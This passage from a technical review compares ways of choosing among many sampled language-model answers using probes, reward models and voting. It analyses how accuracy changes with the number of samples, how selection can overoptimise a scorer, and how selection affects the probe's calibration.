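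- Probes. Gekhman and colleagues trained on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, while Xi and colleagues trained on about one response per question.
- Questions. Even the two experiments with EntityQuestions are not comparable, because Gekhman's used only four types of question, selected to be hard to guess.

The three studies therefore support different claims. Orgad and colleagues show that a probe can prefer a right answer that the model gives once in 30 tries, but they don't report pass@30, so it is unclear how much of the total gap this recovers. The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues is the best evidence on what separates a probe from perfect accuracy at very large n. Only Xi and colleagues measure the shape of the curve directly, and their measurements stop at n = 32. Gekhman and colleagues report only the point at n = 1,000, but the subset formula could produce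 every point from n = 1 to n = 1,000 from the answers they have already scored.

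## Measured curves in mathematics and multi-step reasoning

A factual answer is often a single name, but a solution to a mathematics problem can run to hundreds of tokens, and the mistake that makes it wrong can be anywhere in them. A probe that reads one token can detect the mistake only if the hidden state at that token contains information about it. Researchers have therefore built scorers for mathematics that read more of each response, or that read all the responses to a question together.

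### A reward and a weight for every token

Guo and colleagues introduced their scorer in May 2025 as ELHSR and later renamed it SWIFT. For each token t, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector h_t and computes two numbers:

r_t = w_r·h_t + b_r

g_t = sigmoid(w_g·h_t + b_g)

The reward r_t is evidence for or against the response, and the gate g_t sets how much that evidence counts. The score of the whole response is the weighted average

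R = Σ_t g_t·r_t / Σ_t g_t

For three tokens with rewards of 1, 1 and −4, a plain average gives −0.67. Gates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give a score of −3.0, because most of the weight falls on the third token. Each formula is linear apart from the sigmoid, but their combination is slightly more flexible than logistic regression. The scorer has about 270,000 parameters for Llama-3.1-8B.

In Guo and colleagues' examples, tokens near the end of a response often have the largest effect. One response to a problem about a cubic equation switches to Python code and puts an unevaluated expression in the answer box. The marker that ends the response contributes −18.6, and the overall score is −7.4. Removing the gates lowered accuracy on MATH from 57.5% to 54.8%, averaged over three models and three values of n.

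### Curves up to 64 solutions

Each test set has 500 questions. Besides MATH and GSM8K, the table includes AQuA (algebra problems with five answer options) and a set of questions about what pieces of code do. The models generated responses at temperature 1, and Guo and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each model and dataset.

| Dataset | Model | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | Minimum share of the gap at n = 64 |
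|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 49.8% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 24% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 29% |
| | Ministral-8B | 51.0% | 57.8% | 61.6% | 62.8% | 24% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 53.0% | 80.0% | 86.4% | 87.6% | 74% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4% | 90.6% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 52% |
| | Ministral-8B | 79.6% | 89.8% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 68% |
| AQuA | Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 70.4% | 70.8% | 50% |
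| | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 69.6% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 50% |
| | Ministral-8B | 56.6% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 78.0% | 49% |
| Code questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.6% | 74.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% | 71% |
| | Ministral-8B | 54.4% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 68% |

The accuracy tables do not include pass@n, so the share of the gap cannot be calculated exactly. The last column gives a lower bound, calculated using accuracy at n = 1 as the baseline and the maximum possible ceiling of 100%. On AQuA, the true share is probably close to this bound, because even a model guessing among five options would nearly always be right at least once in 64 tries. On MATH, the true share could be much higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would be 36% if pass@64 were 90%, and 47% if pass@64 were 80%.

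In all eleven rows, accuracy rises more between one response and four than between four and 64. Going from 16 responses to 64 adds at most 3.2 points in any row.

Accuracy falls in two cases, for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH between n = 16 and n = 64 and for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K between n = 4 and n = 16. Each drop is a net loss of five questions out of 500. Even if only five answers changed, all for the worse, a sign test would give p = 0.06, and changes in both directions would make the evidence weaker. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, or whole numbers of questions, which suggests that each comes from a single draw of n responses. Averaging over many subsets would have made them less noisy.

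Other versions of the scorer help separate trends from noise. A version that reads only four layers of Llama-3.1-8B shows no dip on GSM8K, with accuracy rising from 89.4% to 90.8% to 92.0%. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, Guo and colleagues report six versions that read hidden states: the main scorer, four with other loss functions and one without gates. From n = 16 to n = 64, accuracy fell for five of the six and did not change for the sixth. A seventh version, which reads the model's raw token scores, gained one point. All seven probably chose from the same responses, so the five falls are not independent evidence of a decline, but they do suggest that extra samples had largely stopped helping.

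The same comparison casts doubt on the largest late rise, from 59.4% to 62.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. In the seven other versions with printed results, the change over that step was between −1.0 and +1.4 points. Guo and colleagues chose cross-entropy loss for the main scorer because it had the highest average accuracy on these same test questions, which slightly biases the printed curve upward.

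Using a pairwise loss instead of cross-entropy made little difference to average accuracy on MATH (57.0% against 57.5%). With eight responses per question, the cross-entropy probe's training data already included many right and wrong answers to the same question, unlike the data for Xi and colleagues' probe.

SWIFT averaged 57.5% on MATH, compared with 52.9% for the best of six text-based reward models. Some of the six lost accuracy at larger n. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one of them on SWIFT's training data, and it nearly matched SWIFT on GSM8K (88.4% against 89.0%) but not on MATH (51.1%). The comparison does not include majority voting.

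### Decision trees, and a comparison with voting

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) makes that comparison. Its scorer, LiLaVe, uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees of threshold tests, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. LiLaVe takes the hidden states of the last 16 tokens at five layers, scores each of these 80 states separately and averages the scores. On GSM8K, the trees distinguished right from wrong responses better than logistic regression and two small neural networks did, although the researchers tuned the networks only lightly.

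The experiment used up to 16 responses per question, sampled from Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1. The questions came from MATH, a collection of linear equations, and two versions of GSM-Symbolic, which consists of GSM8K problems rewritten from templates. The results are plotted as curves without printed accuracies, so the recovered share cannot be calculated from them. At the larger values of n, choosing the response with the highest score was less accurate than majority voting, and both were far less accurate than a perfect selector would have been.

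This was hard to predict from pooled AUROC, which was 0.88 on MATH, 0.93 on the linear equations, and 0.84 and 0.78 on the two versions of GSM-Symbolic. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that high-scoring wrong responses are the cause.

### Weighting votes by probe score

Weighted voting, which combines the probe with voting, worked best in their experiments at every n and on all four datasets. It adds up the scores of all responses that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

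In the example of the river in Seville, the two "Guadalquivir" responses scored 0.61 and 0.72, a total of 1.33. The three "Guadiana" responses scored 0.78, 0.14 and 0.35, a total of 1.27. Weighted voting therefore returns the right answer, though majority voting and probe selection both return the wrong one.

If an answer makes up a fraction q of the model's responses and those responses have an average score s, its total score over n responses is about n·q·s when n is large. Weighted voting therefore converges on the answer with the largest q·s, whereas majority voting converges on the one with the largest q.

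This makes weighted voting robust to a single misleading score but poor at selecting correct answers that are rare. Suppose a correct answer has q = 0.05 and s = 0.9, and a common wrong one has q = 0.6 and s = 0.1. The products are 0.045 and 0.06, so the wrong answer wins despite its much lower scores. The totals also depend on the scores' values, not just their order. If a scorer gives right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.5, it ranks them perfectly, but a wrong answer that is twice as common as the right one still wins the vote.

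### Scoring all the candidates together

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a scorer to learn how to combine evidence from different responses. Their Multi-Sequence Verifier (MSV) works in four steps:

1. It collects the last-layer hidden states of the final-answer tokens from all n responses and labels each with the response it came from.
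2. It passes them through one transformer block, the kind of layer that language models consist of. Attention in this block lets the vector for one token draw on the vectors for others. Separate attention patterns cover all responses, tokens within one response, and responses with mathematically equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The block learns how to mix the three.
3. It adds a learned function of the share of responses that agree with each answer.
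4. It computes a logit for each response, averages the logits of equivalent answers and converts the average into a probability.

The last step gives all responses with the same answer the same score, so the system chooses among distinct answers. Averaging, unlike weighted voting, does not automatically favour common answers. MSV learns from the training data how much agreement should count.

The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. Kim and colleagues sampled 64 responses per problem at temperature 1, limited each to 4,096 tokens, then prompted the model for a final answer. They tested on 448 problems from each of four collections, including olympiad problems and AIME, a US competition for strong school students, and on 134 problems from AMC12, another US competition. They trained the scorers on 64 responses to each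 of 224 other problems.

Kim and colleagues compared MSV with a conventional probe that scores each response separately. This probe is not linear. It is a two-layer neural network that reads the last token of the answer. They also trained a version of MSV on one response at a time, which has the same transformer block but no access to the other candidates. At n = 64, the accuracies were:

| Benchmark | Single sample | Majority vote | Probe | Probe-weighted vote | MSV, one response | MSV, 64 responses |
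|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.6% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 76.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.1% | 48.4% | 51.1% | 52.2% | 46.3% | 53.7% |
| AMC12 | 39.7% | 44.0% | 52.7% | 53.9% | 51.6% | 58.7% |
| AIME | 27.5% | 35.9% | 49.0% | 47.9% | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 24.3% | 27.9% | 33.4% | 32.1% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

The full MSV is the most accurate on all five benchmarks, and its probabilities for the answers it selects are also better calibrated. The extra size of the transformer block does not explain this, because the one-response version has the same block and does worse than the smaller probe on every benchmark.

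Weighted voting is more accurate than the probe on the three benchmarks with the highest single-sample accuracy and less accurate on the other two. This fits the q·s rule, since correct answers are more often rare on hard problems. In one Omni-MATH problem with 16 responses, the only correct response got the highest probe score but lost the weighted vote because no other response agreed with it.

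Unlike LiLaVe, the probe beats majority voting everywhere, by 13 points on AIME. The two experiments use different models, scorers and problems, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. It may be the token limit. A response cut off mid-reasoning still has to give an answer, which majority voting counts in full but the probe may learn to score low.

Kim and colleagues do not report pass@n either, but the AMC12 results place the probe's share of the gap between 22% and 69%. The share is at least 22% because pass@n cannot exceed 100%, and at most 69% because pass@n cannot be lower than the 58.7% that MSV achieved by choosing from the same responses.

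### Why the advantage grows with n

Averaging the five benchmarks, with equal weight for each, gives these curves:

| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 40.0% | 43.4% | 45.5% | 45.9% |
| Probe | 40.0% | 46.9% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| MSV, one response | 40.0% | 46.7% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| MSV, all n responses | 40.0% | 47.0% | 51.7% | 55.0% |
| Advantage of full MSV over probe | – | 0.1 points | 1.2 points | 2.9 points |

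The advantage over the probe is negligible with four responses and grows at each step. It also grows on each benchmark. With four responses, probe-weighted voting is slightly better than MSV on all five benchmarks. The largest advantage at n = 64, six points on AMC12, is only eight problems. Without AMC12, the average advantage would be 2.1 points.

Part of the explanation is that four responses give a poor estimate of how common an answer is. An answer that the model gives 20% of the time has a 41% chance of not appearing in four samples. In 64 samples it appears about 13 times, give or take three. Averaging 13 logits also removes most of the random variation between responses with the same answer, while at n = 4 there is often only one logit to average. But the probe becomes more affected by that variation as n grows.

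An experiment on Omni-MATH suggests that knowing which answers agree accounts for most of the gain. Kim and colleagues retrained MSV without averaging the logits and replaced the software that identifies equivalent answers with less accurate methods. At n = 64, accuracy was 34.8% with the original software and 33.6% when a coin flip decided whether two answers matched, compared with 33.4% for the ordinary probe. Kim and colleagues rightly present the small drop as evidence of robustness, but it also eliminated most of MSV's advantage over the probe. The drop of 1.2 points is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 1.5 points in the coin-flip case.

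A related test with 16 responses to AIME problems supports the same conclusion. In this test, the verifier also scored answers from partway through the reasoning. Removing the attention pattern for equivalent answers lowered pooled AUROC from 0.953 to 0.922, while removing the pattern that covers all responses left it unchanged.

The size of the gain varies with the model. Kim and colleagues repeated the n = 64 comparison with three other models and, in each case, MSV beat the best method based on separate scores, with or without weighted voting:

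| Model | Benchmark | Probe | Probe-weighted vote | MSV, 64 responses | Lead over best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME | 61.2% | 63.6% | 66.3% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME | 52.2% | 50.9% | 53.6% | 0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MATH | 23.9% | 33.8% | 37.8% | 4.0 points |

For the first two models, the best alternative was weighted voting with scores from the one-response version of MSV. For the third, adding probe-weighted votes gained almost ten points, more than twice the further gain from MSV.

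GenSelect, which asks a language model to read several solutions and choose the best, reached 35.6% on AIME with 16 responses when the same 1.5-billion-parameter model was the judge, compared with 44.7% for the probe and 46.2% for MSV. GenSelect took about 130 seconds to judge one group of 16, while MSV took 0.006 seconds.

### Are solutions easier to judge than facts?

On short factual questions, Xi and colleagues' probe recovered at most a third of the gap with 32 responses. On GSM8K, SWIFT recovered at least half of the gap with 64 responses. On MATH, the lower bounds of 24–29% are too low to show whether the share recovered was larger than in factual question answering.

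Orgad and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the same models, number of responses and kind of probe for arithmetic and TriviaQA. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, selecting a response with the probe rather than at random raised accuracy by 18 percentage points in arithmetic and by seven on TriviaQA. As a share of the gap between random-selection accuracy and 100%, the arithmetic gain was still about twice as large.

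A written solution gives a scorer more evidence than a bare name does, because it can contain a step that contradicts an earlier one or a final answer that does not follow from the working. Piotrowski and colleagues found that another model could detect much of this evidence in the text. They ran Phi-3.5-mini's solutions through Llama-3.1-8B and applied a scorer trained on Llama's hidden states. Pooled AUROC was 0.91 on MATH and 0.83 on GSM8K, compared with 0.93 and 0.83 when they used Phi's own hidden states. The signal therefore depends little on information found only inside the model that wrote the solution.

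But some of the errors in these experiments may be unusually easy to spot. Guo and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, and Xi and colleagues at 0.6. On GSM8K, LiLaVe's AUROC rose with the temperature of the responses it scored, and Piotrowski and colleagues suspect that higher temperatures produce more obvious mistakes. On linear equations, however, LiLaVe did better at lower temperatures.

Format is another possible shortcut. Guo and colleagues told the models to put the answer in a box and limited responses to 1,024 tokens. One GSM8K problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two blue bolts and half as many white ones. In a printed response, Llama-3.2-3B introduces an unknown x, gives the solution as 2 + 0.5x and then discusses how to fit it into the box. A scorer could give that response a low score without checking any arithmetic. In Kirin's logic puzzles, a rule based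 only on length and formatting matched the probe until every response had a readable answer. The accuracy tables for SWIFT include no such rule. Kim and colleagues avoided missing answers by prompting the model for an answer, but a scorer could still identify a wrong response by its unfinished reasoning.

The high AUROCs in mathematics do not resolve the question, because they are pooled across problems. Piotrowski and colleagues could predict correctness better than chance from the first few tokens of a response, especially on MATH. Those tokens contain hardly any of the solution, so much of the signal probably reflects the difficulty of the problem. A fair comparison with factual questions would measure within-question AUROC at the same temperature, using only complete, correctly formatted solutions.

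## Whether accuracy flattens or falls at large n

None of these probe curves extends past n = 64, and none shows a drop in accuracy larger than sampling error could explain. Some text-based reward models tested on the same tasks select far less accurate answers as n grows. A probe could do the same at larger n if its highest scores are unreliable, but there is little evidence on whether they are.

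### Crowded scores, flat accuracy and falling accuracy

As n grows, the probe scores of the selected answers tend to cluster near 1, partly because the sigmoid compresses high values. Accuracy can rise, stay flat or fall as this happens, so a claim about any of these patterns needs its own evidence.

| Pattern | Data needed to establish it |
|---|---|
| Winning scores crowd near 1 | The winning scores at each n, without any labels |
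| Accuracy flattens | Accuracy at two values of n on the same questions, with a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude a worthwhile gain |
| Accuracy falls | The same comparison, with the whole interval below zero |

A statistically insignificant rise does not establish a plateau, because a small test can miss a real gain. In the experiment by Xi and colleagues, Qwen's selected accuracy on TriviaQA was 77.8% at both n = 16 and n = 32. If 50 of the 1,000 questions changed between right and wrong, half in each direction, the 95% interval for the change would be about ±1.4 points. That would rule out a gain as large as the 1.9-point rise in pass@n over the same step, but not a gain half that size.

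### A paired test between two values of n

The right test uses only the questions whose result changed. If g questions go from wrong to right and l go from right to wrong, out of Q in total, then

change in accuracy = (g − l) / Q, with a standard error of about √(g + l) / Q

Suppose 1,000 questions give g = 20 and l = 40. Accuracy has fallen by 2 points with a standard error of 0.8, and a sign test gives p of about 0.01. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of nearly 2 points, too large to detect the decline. If researchers average over many subsets of a pool, each question has a fractional accuracy at each n. They can then compute each question's change in accuracy and resample the questions to get a confidence interval.

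Researchers testing whether accuracy falls at large n have to choose the two values of n they will compare before seeing the results. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly high by luck, so comparing it with the last point exaggerates any decline. Finding the peak on half of the questions and testing for a fall on the other half avoids this.

Detecting a small decline in accuracy requires a large test set. If 10% of questions switch between correct and incorrect from one value of n to the other, detecting a true fall of one percentage point with 80% probability takes about 7,800 questions. Guo and colleagues used 500 per dataset.

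### How overoptimization happens

As n grows, the selected response tends to score in a higher range, where the probe had fewer training examples. Guo and colleagues trained each scorer on about 48,000 responses. At n = 64, the selected response typically scores in the top 1/64, a range that would contain about 750 of those training responses. That number falls to about 48 at n = 1,000 and about five at n = 10,000. Most of these would come from easy questions, so the probe has even fewer examples from hard ones.

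Choosing the maximum also favours errors that raise the score. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. But this effect alone does not make the chosen responses worse as n grows. Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of the winner's advantage in score is then error and half is real, so quality keeps rising with n, but more slowly than the score. For accuracy to fall, precision has to be lower among the highest scores than among those just below them.

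Khalaf and colleagues created this situation artificially. They generated 60,000 summaries of one text and scored them with a reward model. They set the true quality of most summaries equal to the score, but reversed the relationship in a top slice of the scores, so that a higher score meant lower quality. Quality rose with n and then fell. Even when the reversed slice was only the top 5%, a softer selection rule beat taking the maximum by about 10% from roughly n = 50 onwards. The difference plausibly appears there because 50 samples have a 92% chance of including at least one response from the top 5%.

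A more realistic experiment followed a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a larger reward model stands in for the truth. Small reward models trained on its preferences selected among as many as 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, quality peaked and then declined as the number of responses grew. Quality here means the larger model's score, so this is only indirect evidence about correctness.

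The curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that rules this out. If the theorem held as stated, the best n would be easy to find. But suppose four score bins, from lowest to highest, hold 50%, 40%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the responses and have precisions of 20%, 60%, 10% and 90%. By the binned formula, accuracy is 42% at n = 3, 14% at n = 40 and 61% at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The curve does have a single peak if precision rises and then falls as the score increases.

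*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the harm from the scorer's errors. Best-of-n returns any particular response at most n times as often as a single draw would. The mean squared error of the scores on selected responses is therefore at most n times that on ordinary responses. If the ordinary error is 0.01, the bound is 0.16 at n = 16 and 1 at n = 100, where it no longer guarantees anything for scores between 0 and 1.

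A second term in Huang and colleagues' bound shrinks as n grows, because larger samples are more likely to contain a good response. The best n balances this term against the one that grows with n. They prove that for some combinations of model and scorer, the loss does grow with n at about the rate in the bound. This is a worst case, and a probe whose errors are spread evenly over the score range would do much better.

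### How far selection moves the output

The usual measure of how much selection changes a model's behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each returned response, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the system is to return it than the model is to produce it in one draw. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. For best-of-n it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

If no two responses share a score, a response that scores higher than a fraction u of all responses to the question is n·u^(n−1) times as likely to be selected from n samples as to be drawn in a single sample. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1)·log u. For the highest-scoring of n responses, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

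| n | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum KL divergence (natural logarithms) | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.91 | 8.21 |

Many papers used this formula as the exact divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long mathematical solutions, but it can be far too high for short answers. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. In the earlier Seville example, where the probe scores highest an answer that the model produces 2% of the time, the divergence approaches log 50, or 3.9, as n grows.

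Training a model to raise its probe score can shift its responses much further than selection can. Selection only picks among responses the model would ordinarily produce, whereas training changes the model's weights step by step towards whatever scores well, so a response that originally appeared once in a billion draws can become the usual one. That shift corresponds to a KL divergence of about 21, which best-of-n would need billions of samples to match. Training also changes the hidden states, so a probe fitted to the old model may be inaccurate on the new one. Developers can limit how far training moves the model by adding a penalty on KL divergence, while in selection the number of samples already limits the divergence.

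Selection can still favor a wrong answer despite the limit. At n = 1,000, the divergence is below 6, but the one-in-1,000 error described earlier is selected 63% of the time because it outscores everything else.

### Declines in text reward models

The clearest declines come from the reward models that Guo and colleagues compared with SWIFT, their hidden-state scorer. These are the accuracies on AQuA with responses from Ministral-8B, which was right 56.6% of the time with a single response.

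| Scorer | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 48.4% | 34.6% | 27.2% |
| Starling-7B | 56.4% | 48.6% | 42.8% |
| Skywork-Llama3.1-8B | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Eurus-7B, fine-tuned | 71.2% | 71.8% | 71.0% |
| SWIFT | 75.2% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

With Eurus-7B, taking the response the probe scores highest out of 64 is less accurate than taking one at random. The number of correct answers drops from 242 to 136 out of 500, and sampling error cannot explain the fall. The table does not show which questions changed, but a paired test would be weakest if no question was right at both values of n. That would mean 242 losses and 136 gains, and p would still be below one in ten million.

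Fine-tuning Eurus-7B on the datasets and model-written solutions from the experiment removed the decline, so reading text instead of hidden states did not cause it. The original version was probably giving high scores to features of Ministral's responses that it had not learned to judge. SWIFT also trains on responses from the model whose answers it will score, which may explain much of its stability. A probe applied to a new model or a new type of question would not have that advantage.

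Accuracy also fell with reward models other than Eurus-7B. On CoinFlip, a symbolic reasoning task, accuracy dropped from 62.4% to 40.4% to 15.2% as n grew when the reward model Math-Shepherd-7B chose among responses from Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues found a milder pattern on GSM8K, where best-of-n with another reward model first improved accuracy for several language models and then reduced it.

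### Plateaus depend on the scorer

In experiments by Brown and colleagues, the accuracy of majority voting, a reward model and reward-weighted voting all levelled off at around 100 samples. Going from there to 10,000 samples raised accuracy on MATH by at most 0.91 points, or about one of the 128 problems. This gain is too small to distinguish a true plateau from a very slow rise, but either way the extra 9,900 samples were of almost no practical use.

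Better scorers can continue to benefit. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 reward models and language-model judges, weighting each by its estimated accuracy. They sampled up to 1,024 responses from Llama 3.3 70B to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Simpler selectors soon levelled off, but the weighted combination kept improving. At 100 samples, averaged over four benchmarks, the accuracies were:

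| Selector | Accuracy | Share of the gap (single-sample baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% | – |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 16% |
| Single top-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 18% |
| Weighted combination | 87.7% | 82% |
| Pass@100 | 91.9% | 100% |

The shares are calculated from the accuracies. A misleading response is selected only if many scorers wrongly rate it highly, which is much rarer than one scorer doing so. Each added scorer helps less, because scorers tend to make the same mistakes on hard questions. Probes that read the same hidden states would probably share even more errors. The method also needs labels for about 1% of the questions, and one version groups questions by how often the model's responses are right, which would not be known in deployment.

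### When more attempts cost more than they gain

Unit tests limit accuracy in a different way, because some wrong programs pass them. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then checked that program against a much more thorough set. This is filtering, so accuracy cannot fall as the number of attempts grows, but it approaches a ceiling below 100%. For many weaker models, this ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

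But a wrong program that passes can be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, 0 for none and a penalty for a wrong one. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. At that penalty, returning a program raises the expected score only if the program has more than an 80% chance of being correct. The model solves easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where a larger share of passing programs are wrong.

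This effect can be strong. Suppose that the tests accept every correct program and 2% of wrong ones. Then 2% of the accepted programs are wrong on a task that the model solves half the time, and 66% are wrong on a task that it solves 1% of the time.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in mathematics solutions collected for training. Human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They judged 28% to be wrong when the problem had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language-model judges marked much smaller shares wrong, 12% to 24% for one and 7% to 13% for the other, but these shares also rose with the number of attempts.

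The same reasoning applies to a probe when the system can decline to answer. Extra samples can raise the number of correct answers while also replacing harmless refusals with confident mistakes.

### The evidence for probes

No correctness probe has shown a comparable decline. SWIFT's accuracy on mathematics, code and common-sense tasks never fell by more than one point between successive values of n. In Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA results, accuracy is flat at the largest values of n, and accuracy with the probe that Kim and colleagues tested was still rising at n = 64.

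At n = 1,000, the answers that Gekhman and colleagues' probe selected were still 10 points more accurate than a random sample, so accuracy did not collapse as it did with Eurus-7B. It may have peaked at some smaller n and then declined modestly.

These results suggest that accuracy usually flattens rather than falls as n increases to 64. They are weak evidence about larger n, because if the probe's scores were unreliable only in the top 0.1%, about 6% of selections at n = 64 would be affected. An experiment on larger n could sample several thousand responses to each of several thousand questions and use a paired test to compare accuracy at, say, n = 64 and n = 1,000.

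### Choosing n on held-out questions

The simplest remedy is to measure the accuracy curve on labelled questions not used to train the probe and use the n at which it peaks. If the curve flattens, the smallest n on the flat part is best because it requires the least compute.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, automates the search for the peak by converting scores to percentiles and finding the n at which the slope of the estimated curve is zero. For a correctness probe, this has little advantage over reading the peak off a curve computed with the subset formula, and it could stop at the wrong point if the curve has several turning points.

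Either method requires labelled questions that resemble those the system will face. The best n can also differ between questions, so using a single value is a compromise. Suppose that accuracy on half the questions follows the pattern of the earlier invented probe A, which keeps rising towards 62%, and accuracy on the other half follows that of probe B, which peaks at 46% and then falls. The best single n in the table is 4, which gives 50% accuracy overall. Choosing n separately for each type would give almost 54%, but the system has no direct way to tell the types apart.

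### Soft and pessimistic selection

Khalaf and colleagues also tested soft best-of-n, which returns response i with probability proportional to exp(λ·s_i), where s_i is the response's score. At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In their experiments, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ maintained peak quality at values of n where ordinary best-of-n had declined.

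Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which they call inference-time pessimism. It works in three steps:

1. Sample N responses and find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, s_i − c)/β is 1. The constant β sets the degree of caution.
2. Sample further responses one at a time. Accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, s − c), so that anything below the cutoff has no chance.
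3. Return the first accepted response, or one more ordinary sample if N attempts produce none.

The five responses about Seville illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of these rules. The highest-scoring response is wrong with the original scores but right once the top two scores are swapped. The table's results for the pessimistic rule depend on the assumption that the second batch resembles the first.

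| Rule | Correct, original scores | Correct, top two exchanged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Highest score | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Soft selection, λ = 4 | 51% | 59% | 55% |
| Pessimistic selection, β = 0.2 | 59% | 65% | 62% |

Both rules lose a lot of accuracy when the probe's first choice is right, but they do better than that choice when it is wrong. The pessimistic rule does particularly well here because its cutoff, 0.37, excludes the two wrong responses with low scores.

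Soft and pessimistic selection help most at large n, because both limit how much a high score can increase a response's chances. With scores between 0 and 1, soft selection at λ = 4 makes a response at most 55 times as likely as in a single draw, and pessimistic selection at β = 0.2 makes it at most about six times as likely. A misleading response that the model gives once in 1,000 draws would therefore be returned at most 5.5% of the time under the soft rule and 0.6% under the pessimistic one, however many samples the system takes. The limits also apply to rare correct answers. If the model gives the right answer once in 30 draws, the pessimistic rule with this β returns it at most about 20% of the time, even if the probe ranks it first by a wide margin.

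Pessimistic selection also needs a second batch of samples, and the setting to tune is β instead of n. The best β depends on the scorer's error and on how often the model produces good responses, both of which are usually unknown. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of pessimistic selection stayed nearly steady at values of n where best-of-n declined. Their theorem guarantees a minimum performance as n grows, but accuracy that starts above this minimum can still fall towards it. They also note that ordinary best-of-n may be good enough when n is well tuned. These experiments used reward models, so how much either rule would help a correctness probe remains to be measured.

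## What selection does to the probe's calibration

Users can also treat the winning score as an estimate of how likely the selected answer is to be correct. A probe can select answers well even when these estimates are poor. Even if it is well calibrated on single responses, it tends to be overconfident about the ones it selects.

### Errors that cannot change the winner

Passing every score through the same increasing function changes the stated probabilities but not which response scores highest, so the system returns the same answer. One example is temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfident classifiers, which divides every logit by a constant T fitted on labelled data. With T = 2, logits of 3 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, and the probabilities fall from 0.95 and 0.73 to 0.82 and 0.62. The first response still scores higher, so temperature scaling cannot improve selection. Isotonic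 regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can affect the choice only by giving two responses the same score and creating a tie.

Xi and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the confidence that Qwen3-14B states in its answers. On TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013 while the AUROC stayed at 0.825.

The five training runs of the probe that Kim and colleagues tested also show that calibration can vary with little effect on selected accuracy. On Omni-MATH, the ECE of the probe's scores averaged 0.121, with a standard deviation of 0.059 between runs, while selected accuracy with four responses had a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points. The runs evidently ranked the responses almost identically but scored them at different levels.

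An error in the question term also doesn't affect selection, because all responses to a question share that term. Only errors that differ between responses to the same question can change which one the probe chooses. Suppose two responses have a 60% and a 50% chance of being correct. If the probe overstates both chances by 10 points, it still chooses the first response, but if it overstates only the second by 20 points, it chooses the second.

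Kim and colleagues argue that better calibration leads to better selection. Their main evidence is a lower Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). But the Brier score also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones. Xi and colleagues split it into three parts:

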